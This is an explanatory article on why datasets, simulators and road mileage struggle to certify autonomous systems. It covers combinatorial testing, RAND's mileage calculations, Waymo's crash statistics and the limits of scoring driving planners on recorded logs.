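# Why fixed datasets and simulators miss real-world variation, and what that means for certifying autonomous systems

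## What a test before deployment would have to cover

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Driverless cars are the best-known example, and others include delivery drones, robot arms and software agents (programs that operate other programs on a user's behalf). Developers test these systems before release, mostly on recorded data, in simulators and in limited trials. Some engineers object that real environments vary in more ways than these tests can represent, so passing them is not enough to certify a system as safe. Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, trace the difficulty to "open world" settings such as public roads, which nobody can fully specify in formal terms. Judging the objection requires some idea of what a sufficient test would cover.

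### A street corner

A driverless car might approach a town junction early on a winter morning, with roadworks in one lane and garbage bins out for collection. In *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*, Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) give test engineers a scheme for describing such a place. The first layer is the road itself, with its markings, signs and potholes. The second covers roadside buildings, trees and lamp posts, the third covers temporary changes such as the roadworks, and the fourth covers everything that moves or could move. The fifth layer is weather and light, and the sixth is digital information, including the current state of the traffic lights.

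Even this list of purely physical factors is long. The excavator counts as a movable object although it is standing still. A bin may be at the kerb or rolling into the lane. Snow may cover the lane markings before the car arrives or while it approaches, and the scheme treats these as different cases.

Scholtes and colleagues deliberately leave out goals and social norms, which matter a good deal at a junction. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) list many more factors they found relevant to validating autonomous vehicles. These include civilians who direct traffic, pedestrians who cross mid-block, and children, who may be unable to follow the rules. Local custom matters too, and Koopman and Fratrik point out that in Pittsburgh the first driver at a red light sometimes turns left as soon as it changes. Some lanes reverse direction at certain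 hours. The car's condition also varies, since mud, salt spray or smashed insects can cover a sensor and a bent bracket can misalign one.

Timing also changes the scene. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb one second later may be too close for the car to stop. Other people at the junction also respond to the car. A waiting driver may give way if the car creeps forward, but go first if it hesitates. A *degree of freedom* is an independent way in which the environment, or the system's interaction with it, can vary.

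### Terms

Developers can limit the conditions in which a system is meant to operate. These stated conditions, such as places, roads, speeds and weather, make up its *operational design domain* (ODD). ASAM, a standards association for the vehicle industry, gives the examples of a slow shuttle that runs on fixed city routes among pedestrians and cyclists, and a motorway system for divided four-lane roads in dry conditions only. An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a human driver while engaged. It can be safe with a narrow ODD, provided that it also copes when it ends up outside that ODD.

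A *scenario* describes a sequence of events in which engineers test the system, including the road, conditions and other participants. A *dataset* is a fixed collection of recordings, usually from vehicle sensors. A *simulator* is a program that computes how the vehicle and its surroundings would move and, often, what the sensors would register.

In an *open-loop test*, the system receives recorded data, and its output doesn't affect what comes next. If the software decides to brake for a pedestrian, the recording continues unchanged. In a *closed-loop test*, the system's actions change what it meets next. The choice often depends on which part of the software is being tested. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), *OpenSCENARIO*, an established format for describing scenarios, serves closed-loop tests of the planner (the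 part that chooses the car's path) but not open-loop tests of perception (the part that detects objects).

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a system and the data it meets in use. *Certification* is a formal decision that a system meets the requirements for a stated use. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a fairly modest example, covering cars that park themselves at no more than 30 km/h. The manufacturer must meet general requirements on design and safety management. It also selects from a list the scenarios that fit the system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to operate. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing and may demand further scenarios.

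One of the listed tests places the "smallest relevant object" in the car's path at up to eight kinds of location, including behind a curve on a ramp. The regulation defines this object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, as specified by the manufacturer. The car must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path, but this test does not have to include a person smaller than the one the manufacturer specifies.

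### Five requirements

Suppose that a system passes every test in a set. Anyone who concludes from this alone that the system is safe enough to release relies on five assumptions about the set:

- Coverage: it contains the situations that matter for safety.
- Exposure: the testers know how often each of those situations occurs in real operation.
- Fidelity: it reproduces them accurately enough for the results to carry over.
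- Reaction: the surroundings respond to the system's actions as real ones would.
- Stability: the results remain true after the world or the software changes.

If any one of these fails, passing the test does not show that the system is safe, however well the set meets the other four. The standard is demanding but does not require perfection, because "safe" means that the remaining risk is acceptable. A regulator who has other evidence, such as a safety case or reports from vehicles in service, can set a lower standard for the tests.

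The size of a dataset is a poor guide to its coverage. *How Can We Provide Assured Autonomy?* (Kuhn, 2024), a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a program that had to decide whether a satellite image contained an aeroplane. The researchers had 21,151 images from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California. A model trained on the larger southern set did worse on the northern images, while a model trained on the smaller northern set showed no such drop on the southern images. The researchers had described the images by 12 features, each with three levels, and they compared which pairs of feature values occurred in each set. About 12% of the pairs in the northern images never appeared in the southern ones, while 2% of the pairs in the southern images never appeared in the northern ones. This is a single comparison, and Kuhn grants that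 the link between missing combinations and accuracy needs much more work.

A test can show how a system behaves in a situation without showing how often the situation arises, so testers would have to estimate that frequency, or exposure, separately. Bakirtzis and his co-authors imagine a drone that must land on the spot if it loses its wireless connection, possibly on top of a delivery robot. The signal rarely fails among suburban houses but fails more often between dense blocks of concrete and steel, so the same drone with the same software carries a higher risk there. Testers also can't ignore improbable cases, because a situation that arises once in a million trips will occur about every ten days in a fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day. Measuring such frequencies on the road requires driving enormous distances, which is one reason engineers turned to testing selected scenarios.

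The fidelity a test needs depends on its purpose. A planner may need only the road, the signs and the moving objects, as Scholtes and colleagues observe, whereas a perception system also has to cope with roadside clutter and weather. Drones have different demands. In *AutonomyLens*, Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang (2026) list wind gusts, sensor noise and lost satellite signals as disturbances that act directly on the flight controls, and they find that widely used simulators only partly support these conditions. Their claim rests on their experience and on interviews with practitioners, because the paper proposes an early-stage tool and reports no measurements of the gap between simulation and reality.

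A test has to show how other road users react to the system, and a recording cannot do that once the system acts differently from the recorded driver. Closed-loop simulation can, but only to the extent that its simulated drivers and pedestrians behave like real ones. For example, if a simulated driver always gives way at the junction, a car that drives too aggressively would look competent.

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes real traffic conditions as potentially infinite and changing over time. If a city moves a bus stop or the developer ships an update, an earlier pass applies only to the old street layout or the old software. Bakirtzis and colleagues therefore propose that regulators approve a system for a particular use in a particular context and keep revising that approval as evidence comes in, much as the US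 Food and Drug Administration first approves some drugs for limited uses. The United Nations rules of June 2026 also require manufacturers to monitor performance after release (UN News, 2026).

### Counting the combinations

A large company could afford to simulate every combination of twelve factors at the junction, with five levels for each factor. The factors might include the light, the rain, the state of the road surface, the dirt on the sensors and the moment at which the pedestrian steps out. People who doubt that tests can achieve coverage often begin by counting the combinations, and here there are 5¹², or 244,140,625. If each takes one minute to simulate, a single processor needs about 464 years to run them all, but 10,000 processors need about 17 days.

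Each additional factor multiplies the total by five. Twenty factors give 5²⁰ combinations, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, which would take the same 10,000 processors about 18,000 years to test. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review of search methods, therefore limits exhaustive search to scenario spaces that are fully discrete and reasonably small. Real streets meet neither condition, because speed, distance and brightness vary continuously, and even five levels for each is a crude simplification. Random sampling avoids testing every combination, but it is inefficient when dangerous scenarios are rare, according to the same review.

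Most combinations do not need a test of their own, so the count overstates how many tests are required. If a car reliably stops for a pedestrian in light rain, the colour of the shop behind her will seldom change the result. Failures in ordinary software support this. Kuhn reports that in 15 years of recall data for medical devices, a single factor was enough to cause 65% of the software faults, and no more than two were needed for 96%. Collections of failures from web browsers, servers and databases showed a similar pattern, and none contained a failure that needed more than six factors.

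### Combinatorial testing

Combinatorial testing, or t-way testing, builds on this regularity. A t-way test set includes every combination of values for any *t* of the factors, without including every combination of all of them. Take three things that may be present or absent at the junction: rain, low sun and a cyclist. They allow eight combinations, but four tests are enough to cover all pairs:

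| Test | Rain | Low sun | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | yes |

The table includes all four combinations of settings for any two columns. Testers call such a table a covering array. No test in this one combines rain, low sun and a cyclist, so it would miss a failure that requires all three. A three-way set would catch that failure, but it would require running all eight tests.

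The saving becomes very large with more factors. According to NIST, the number of tests needed for *t*-way coverage of *n* factors with *v* values each is proportional to vᵗ log n, so it grows slowly as factors are added but quickly as values are added. For twenty factors with five values each, as few as 45 tests cover every pair, according to the reference chapter *Combinatorial Testing*. Six-way coverage needs at least 5⁶ = 15,625 tests, because any six factors have that many combinations of values. Actual arrays are larger, but even ten times that minimum would occupy the 10,000 processors for about a quarter of an hour.

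The method has also worked on driving software. *ComOpT* (2021) describes a tool that applied it in a simulator to Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. The tool found scenarios in which the car hit crossing pedestrians or could not complete a simple right turn. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* cites a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues, in which three-way tests found every type of fault under study in all experiments, while random and search-based testing did not always do so. The same NIST page lists four factors in a well-known fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. A four-way test set would have included that combination if its designers had listed the truck's height and the brightness of the sky behind it among the factors to vary.

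Much depends on that proviso. Kuhn, in an early summary, called the evidence on few-factor failures "certainly not conclusive", and NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* still offers no guarantee of finding every defect. The evidence also comes largely from conventional programs, where testers can check their list of factors by seeing which branches run, meaning which of the alternative paths the program takes depending on its inputs. If the testers have modelled the inputs properly, a covering array should make the program run practically every branch. A branch that never runs is a sign that they missed a factor or chose its levels badly.

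There is no such warning with a neural network, the kind of program that recognises objects in most driverless cars. It runs the same code for every image, and its behaviour depends on numerical weights learned in training, so the tests can run all of the code and still omit the low sun. NIST regards the assurance of such systems as an unsolved problem and suggests that measuring coverage of the inputs may be the only way to judge whether testing was adequate. That measurement also starts from a list that people have drawn up.

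The number of factors alone therefore does not prove that tests must fall short. Testing twenty known factors at sensible levels is feasible, and a narrow ODD, such as a parking garage, shortens the list further. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) systematically derives families of scenarios by crossing the parameters of an ODD with 21 driving behaviours, but no such procedure can vary a parameter that is missing from its input. The argument against certification by testing depends on whether developers know the relevant factors and have listed them. Koopman and Fratrik, who had worked on a variety of autonomous vehicle projects, called their own long list "almost certainly incomplete". They also warned that some combinations of factors produce dangerous results even after engineers have dealt with each factor separately.

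## The RAND mileage calculation and what robotaxi miles have shown since

Over enough miles, driving on public roads will expose a car to dirty sensors, odd local customs and whatever else its engineers forgot to list, about as often as it would encounter them in service. The developer then only has to count failures. But fatal crashes are rare even among human drivers, so it takes a very long time to record enough of them to draw a useful conclusion.

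*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the American research institute RAND, calculated how long autonomous vehicles would have to be driven to demonstrate their safety. It starts from US figures for 2013, when 32,719 people died on the roads and Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Google's test cars, the forerunners of today's Waymo robotaxis, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015. Human drivers travel about 70 times that distance for each death.

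### Miles without a death

Suppose that a car has the same small probability *F* of a fatal failure in every mile, and that one mile has no influence on the next. Its chance of getting through a single mile is 1 − F, and its chance of getting through *n* miles is (1 − F)ⁿ. A fleet that drives *n* miles without a death may have a low failure rate, or it may have been lucky. To rule out luck at a confidence level *C*, the tester chooses *n* so that a fleet with failure rate *F* would have only a 1 − C chance of a clean record:

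(1 − F)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing gives the zero-failure formula:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

At 95% confidence, the numerator is ln(0.05), or −2.996. The human death rate makes F equal to 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and for a number this small, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F. The result is 274.8 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock round to 275 million. Dividing three by F gives nearly the same number. They imagine 100 cars, more than any company was known to have at the time, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. These cars would cover 21.9 million miles a year and need about 12.5 years to reach 275 million.

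The 95% confidence level means that a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would complete 275 million miles without a death only 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the cars are safe. A safer fleet can easily fail this test too, since one with half the human death rate would still have a 78% chance of at least one death within that distance. If the tester allows for one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

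### Estimating a rate and showing an improvement

Real fleets have failures, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it takes to measure a failure rate and to show that it is lower than the human rate. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of failures observed. To estimate a death rate to within 20% at 95% confidence, the tester has to observe (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the imagined fleet.

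For the comparison with human drivers, they suppose that the cars' true death rate is 20% lower, at 0.872 per 100 million miles. The test should wrongly declare the cars safer no more than 5% of the time, and it should detect the real improvement 80% of the time (its *power*). With λ₀ for the human rate and λ₁ for the cars' rate, the distance is

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

which comes to 11.3 billion miles, or 518 years. About 99 people would die in the course of the demonstration. Without the requirement on power the distance falls to 5 billion miles, but the test would then miss the improvement half the time.

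The same formulas give much shorter distances for injuries and crashes, because these happen more often. The figures below, in miles, agree with a recalculation to within rounding.

| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
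| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock chose assumptions that keep these distances short. They treat the human death rate as known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. They also include motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the average rate per mile. Leaving them out would lower the human benchmark and lengthen the test. The assumed 20% improvement matters most. The last test for deaths would take 215 billion miles if the cars were only 5% safer, 11 billion if they were 20% safer, and far fewer if they were several times safer.

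### Earlier work on aircraft software

Software engineers had made the same calculation more than twenty years earlier. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a common requirement for airliners, fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Using the zero-failure formula with hours in place of miles, demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years for one unit running continuously.

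Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA for a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails on average once every 10¹⁰ hours. The first failure would take about 1.14 million years to appear in a test of one unit, or 114 years in a test of 10,000. Butler and Finelli add that such equipment usually costs too much to test more than ten units.

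Butler and Finelli also considered whether developers, who repair a program each time it fails, could plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate as a shortcut. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as the programmers removed bugs. Butler and Finelli extended the trend line and found that the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

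Road safety is a less demanding target than airliner safety, so a test of 275 million miles is long but not absurd. At 25 miles per hour, the death rate with human drivers is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, some 270 times the limit for airliners.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that faster computers now let engineers simulate very extensive testing, but they point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test set-up is trustworthy and judges the results correctly. They also explain that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can carry out, and they reject the common reading that their earlier paper set a fixed numerical limit.

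### When the software changes

All these calculations assume the system doesn't change, but a developer who finds a fault after 200 million miles will repair it. Most repairs improve the system, but some introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody can put an upper limit on the harm a bad repair might do. They see no way to be confident that the repaired program is even as good as the old one except to run it for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

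Few developers would discard the 200 million miles after a software change, since most of the program stays the same, but it is hard to decide how much evidence the old miles still provide. Littlewood and Strigini wanted a measure of how similar two pieces of software are and found that none existed. A small edit to the path-planning software could make one kind of junction dangerous while leaving almost every trip unchanged.

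Repairs also bring smaller and smaller gains, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to be repaired early and those that remain rarely cause failures. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a military-style command and control system, the total running time after 40 failures was about 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was about 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

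### The long tail

Philip Koopman, whose list of road hazards with Fratrik appears above, has applied this reasoning to driving on roads. He argues that dangerous surprises may come from a *long tail*, meaning many kinds of situation that are each very rare but together are not. If so, a developer who drives until something goes wrong, fixes it and drives on may make little progress.

Two imaginary cities show why. In both, a car meets a surprise once every 100 miles on average. The first city has 1,000 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100,000 miles, and the second has a million kinds, each occurring once in 100 million miles. After a million miles in the first city, the developer has met practically every kind, about ten times each. After the same distance in the second, 99% of the kinds are still unseen, and fixing everything found so far removes only 1% of the surprises. A developer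 who records only how often surprises occur can't tell which kind of city the car is in.

A tester can tell them apart by counting the kinds seen exactly once. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, says that the chance that the next observation is of an unseen kind is about

(number of kinds seen once) / (number of observations)

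If one observation is removed from the record at random, it will be new to the rest of the record only if its kind occurred once. The share of such observations therefore indicates how often the next one will be of a new kind. For example, if a fleet has driven a million miles, counts each mile as one observation and has seen 200 kinds of situation exactly once, the chance of a new kind in the next mile is about 200 in a million, or one new kind every 5,000 miles.

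The estimate depends on how finely the testers sort situations into kinds. A man in a chicken costume could count as a new kind or as another pedestrian. The estimate also assumes that future miles resemble past ones, so it doesn't account for a new city or a winter storm. Most importantly, a new situation is not necessarily dangerous. A car that has never seen a chicken costume may still stop for it, because the software recognises something moving in the road. The estimate therefore measures how incomplete the test set is, and the developer still has to find out how well the car handles new situations.

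### Milder outcomes and prior evidence

Deaths are the hardest outcome to measure, but a developer can learn much from less severe ones. For example, in its first months in Atlanta, through June 2026, Waymo's cars drove 8.6 million miles without a human driver. At the human crash rates Waymo uses for comparison, human drivers would have about two crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance. Waymo had none, but this is weak evidence, because human drivers would also have none about 15% of the time. Human drivers would have about 56 crashes with any injury over the same distance, and Waymo had seven, a difference far too large to be explained by chance.

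The weakness of this approach is that it infers the risk of deaths from minor crashes. A car that brakes hard and early might avoid most injuries and still have a rare fault that kills. Kalra and Paddock therefore treat injuries and deaths separately. Developers can also speed up testing by making rare events more common in simulation, though this has its own difficulties.

Bayesian statistics offers a formal way to use evidence from before the test. The tester describes a prior belief about the failure rate as a probability distribution and then updates it with the results. In Littlewood and Strigini's version, the chance of surviving a further time *t*, after a time *t₀* without failures, is

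((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

where *a* and *b* describe the prior belief. For a tester who starts with no relevant knowledge, they reduce this to t₀ / (t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing then has an even chance of running for another 1,000. It follows that a tester who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure has to watch a billion hours first.

A strong prior belief shortens the test. With *a* set to 1 and miles in place of hours, *b* works like miles already driven without a death. A tester who sets *b* at 200 million needs only 75 million more miles, instead of 275 million, to become 95% sure that the death rate is below the human one. But this tester was already 89% sure before the test, so most of the confidence comes from whatever justified the 200 million. Littlewood and Strigini make the same objection and insist that such strong beliefs need a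 scientific foundation.

A record of success with similar products gives only limited confidence in a new one. If a development method has produced ten satisfactory systems out of ten, a tester who knows nothing else about it would estimate the chance of an eleventh success at 11/12, or about 92%. That falls short of the certainty an airliner or a driverless car requires.

Simulation could add to the prior evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The company reported that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results deserve some weight, but how much depends on how accurate the reconstructions are.

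### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, now has more than 200 times the mileage that Google's cars had in 2015. Through June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million *rider-only* miles, with no human driver in the car, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Remote staff can answer questions from a car that encounters something unusual, which is called *remote assistance*. RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would need more than eight years to drive as far as Waymo does in one year at its 2026 pace.

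The company counts crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. It compares them with police-reported crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways. Since some districts are more dangerous than others, it also weights the human figures by where its own cars drive. Both rates are crashed vehicles per mile, regardless of fault. Counting collisions instead would make human drivers look about twice as safe, because a collision between two human drivers involves two crashed vehicles.

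The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The 95% intervals are calculated from those counts with the exact Poisson method, a standard method for rare events, and do not include any uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
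| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals cover only chance variation, and errors in the benchmark could shift them. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so the human rates for those are probably too low. It also lacks the data to adjust for time of day.

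Another weakness is that the count of serious crashes may be incomplete. Waymo includes a crash only if a police report confirms its severity, and marks the case as unknown if it has not obtained the report by publication. By subtraction, its figures through December 2025 also contained three serious crashes, against 38 expected. The expected number has since risen by 20, while the count has stayed at three. Waymo may have had a very good half-year, but missing reports could also explain part of the result.

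Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) analyzed 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They divided crashes into eleven types and matched the human data by vehicle type, road type and location. The latest totals use the same approach, but Waymo published them itself, without peer review.

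In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, published an outside analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to Collision Repair Mag, they found 64 such crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles, compared with 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion human miles. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco.

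In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but its cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance at the average rate for the four cities, so one crash more or less would have changed the result completely.

The IIHS study relies on the companies to report their own crashes, and on Waymo for its mileage. Other operators don't publish their miles, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. IIHS president David Harkey called the results evidence of greater safety "on a limited scale" and said that the federal data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Analysts also object that the cars travel only on city roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

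Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a robotaxi stops abruptly and two other vehicles collide while avoiding it, the collision does not count against Waymo, because police data on human drivers would not include a car in that position either. A good average can also hide problems in particular situations. Waymo has issued recalls over school buses and freeway construction zones, for example.

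Despite these limits, the 82% reduction in injury crashes is now strong evidence of fewer injuries, though only for Waymo's cars on the surface streets of a few cities. The record is also good evidence against the most pessimistic view of the long tail of rare events, because the cars must have met a great many new situations in 271 million miles and got through most of them without hurting anyone.

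### Deaths

Waymo makes no separate claim about deaths. It says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result, and it reports fatal crashes only together with serious injuries. Its total mileage is very close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that threshold applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and the published figures do not show whether there have been any.

These figures do allow a rough range for the death rate. If none of the three serious crashes was fatal, the zero-failure formula puts the rate below 1.10 per 100 million miles at 95% confidence, a limit about equal to the human rate in 2013. If all three were fatal, the best estimate is at least 1.1, also about equal to the human rate, and cases with missing police reports could raise it further. The human rate is a poor match because it covers every kind of road and vehicle in the country and counts people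 killed, whereas Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes. The other results make it plausible that the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, but the mileage does not yet support that claim.

That could change fairly soon if the cars are much safer. If their death rate is a fifth of the 2013 human rate, a test over about 580 million miles that allowed up to two deaths would succeed 87% of the time. Waymo drove about 92 million miles in its four older cities in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would reach 580 million in less than two years. Even then, the result would describe a mixture of systems. Waymo combines the miles from all its software and hardware releases because separating them would leave too few miles for each, and the latest release always has the shortest record.

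All of this evidence arrived after the cars were in service. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and passengers and other people on the road faced whatever risk there was while the miles accumulated. Waymo describes its crash statistics as a check after deployment. It decides whether to release a new version based on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Kalra and Paddock had foreseen that test driving would not establish before release whether the cars were safe. They recommended pilot studies, with liability shared among developers, insurers, government and consumers, and regulations that change as the evidence comes in.

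Each expansion again raises the question of how well past miles predict safety in a new city. In July 2026 Waymo announced that it would soon begin driving without a human at the wheel in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. Denver has snowy winters, and hardly any snow falls in the cities where Waymo drove its 271 million miles.

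## Scoring driving software on recorded logs

A developer can test a new software release immediately, before it has driven any miles, by running it on *logs* of past drives. A log records what the sensors registered, where the car went and how everyone around it moved. Testing on logs is cheap, endangers nobody and gives the same result every time, so it was long the usual way to compare planners. However, it is an open-loop test, which means the software never actually drives the car.

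### From recording to score

Suppose that the recorded car is standing behind a delivery van that blocks its lane, and the human driver then pulls out and passes the van. The test program gives the planner the recording up to the moment before the car moves, along with an instruction such as "continue straight". The planner proposes a path for the next few seconds as a series of points. The program measures how far each point lies from the place the human driver had reached by then, averages the distances, and moves on to the next moment in the log. Researchers call the result the displacement error, or L2 error:

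error = (1/n) × Σ |proposed position − human position|

If the human driver moved 2, 6 and 12 metres after one, two and three seconds, a planner that waits behind the van has an average error of 6.7 metres, even though waiting may be safe. But a planner that follows the human's path half a metre closer to the van has an average error of only 0.5 metres, even though it might scrape the van. Many tests therefore also check whether the proposed path would hit anything in the recording.

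The recording stays the same whatever the planner does, so it doesn't show when the van would have driven off if the planner had waited, or whether an oncoming cyclist would have braked if the planner had pulled out two seconds earlier. More recordings of the street would not help, because each one shows only what happened on that occasion.

### How small errors grow

Many planners learn by copying human drivers, which is called *imitation learning*. A human driver who drifts slightly to the left corrects at once, but good drivers rarely drift, so the planner has seen few examples of the road from that position. If the planner drifts, it is more likely to make a second error, which takes the car still further from anything in its training data.

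Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose that a task takes *T* steps, and that on the expert's own drives the software chooses wrongly with an average probability of ε per step. If errors had no effect on later steps, the expected number of errors would be Tε. Ross and Bagnell showed that it can be as high as

T²ε

With an error rate ε of 0.001 over 100 steps, the software would make 0.1 errors per drive if errors did not compound, but the worst-case bound is 10. Since ε is an average over all steps, all the errors could fall on the first step, in which case the software would go wrong at the start of 10% of drives. If it never recovered, each of those drives would contain 100 wrong steps, an average of 10 per drive across all drives. A log test would still count only 0.1 errors per drive, because the recording returns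 the car to the human's path after each error.

A less extreme example appears in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The software predicts a sequence in which each output depends on the one before, so a slip spoils the later outputs until another slip happens to reverse it. The expected number of errors is

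T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹) / 4ε

or about 4.7 for the same figures, 47 times what the log would suggest.

Ross and colleagues prove that errors grow more slowly, only in proportion to *T*, if an expert could recover from each one within a few steps and the tester measures the error rate in the situations the software itself gets into. Their training method, DAgger, collects such situations by letting the software drive. An expert then states what the right action would have been at each point, and the developer adds these answers to the training data.

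Steering is a harder case because software can hardly ever match a human's steering angle exactly, and the bound above counts every mismatch as an error. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that with continuous actions the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a stable system where small disturbances die out by themselves. The proof applies to software that responds smoothly and predictably to its current situation. In their simulations, software that committed to several actions at a time did much better. They also show that simple copying can work if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. Theory therefore explains how software can score well on a log and still drive badly, but experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

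### Log scores compared with driving

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 neural networks to steer a car from camera images in the CARLA driving simulator. They measured each network's steering error on recorded drives, then tested it on 25 trips through a simulated town. The correlation between log error and the share of trips completed had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 1 would be perfect. This figure excludes the half of the results with the highest log errors, which tends to weaken a correlation, but people choosing between good planners also have to compare them within a narrow range of errors.

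Two of the networks had similar errors on the recorded logs. One crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, and the other completed most of its trips. A single large mistake in a bend is enough to put the car off the road, yet it hardly changes the average error over hours of driving.

The correlation rose to 0.77 when Codevilla and colleagues added images from two cameras that faced 30 degrees to the left and right. These images resemble what a car sees when it has gone off course, so they partly test whether the software can recover.

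The next experiment used nuScenes, a popular collection of real drives on which researchers had compared increasingly elaborate planners. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, tested a small network, Ego-MLP, that received no camera images. Its only inputs were the car's speed, acceleration, yaw angle (the direction it points) and a driving command. An earlier network of this kind had also received the car's past path, which Li and colleagues removed because a human had driven it. They compared Ego-MLP with UniAD and VAD, two well-known planners that use cameras as well as the car's own motion. The figures are averages over predictions one, two and three seconds ahead.

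| Planner | Distance from human path | Paths that hit an obstacle | Paths that hit the kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |

A planner with no view of the road matched two that had one on the two usual measures, distance from the recorded path and collisions with obstacles. Li and colleagues added a kerb measure that does separate them, so the matching scores were partly due to the choice of measures. Li and colleagues also gave VAD blank images, and its planned paths hardly got worse. When they set its speed input to 100 metres per second, its paths became absurd.

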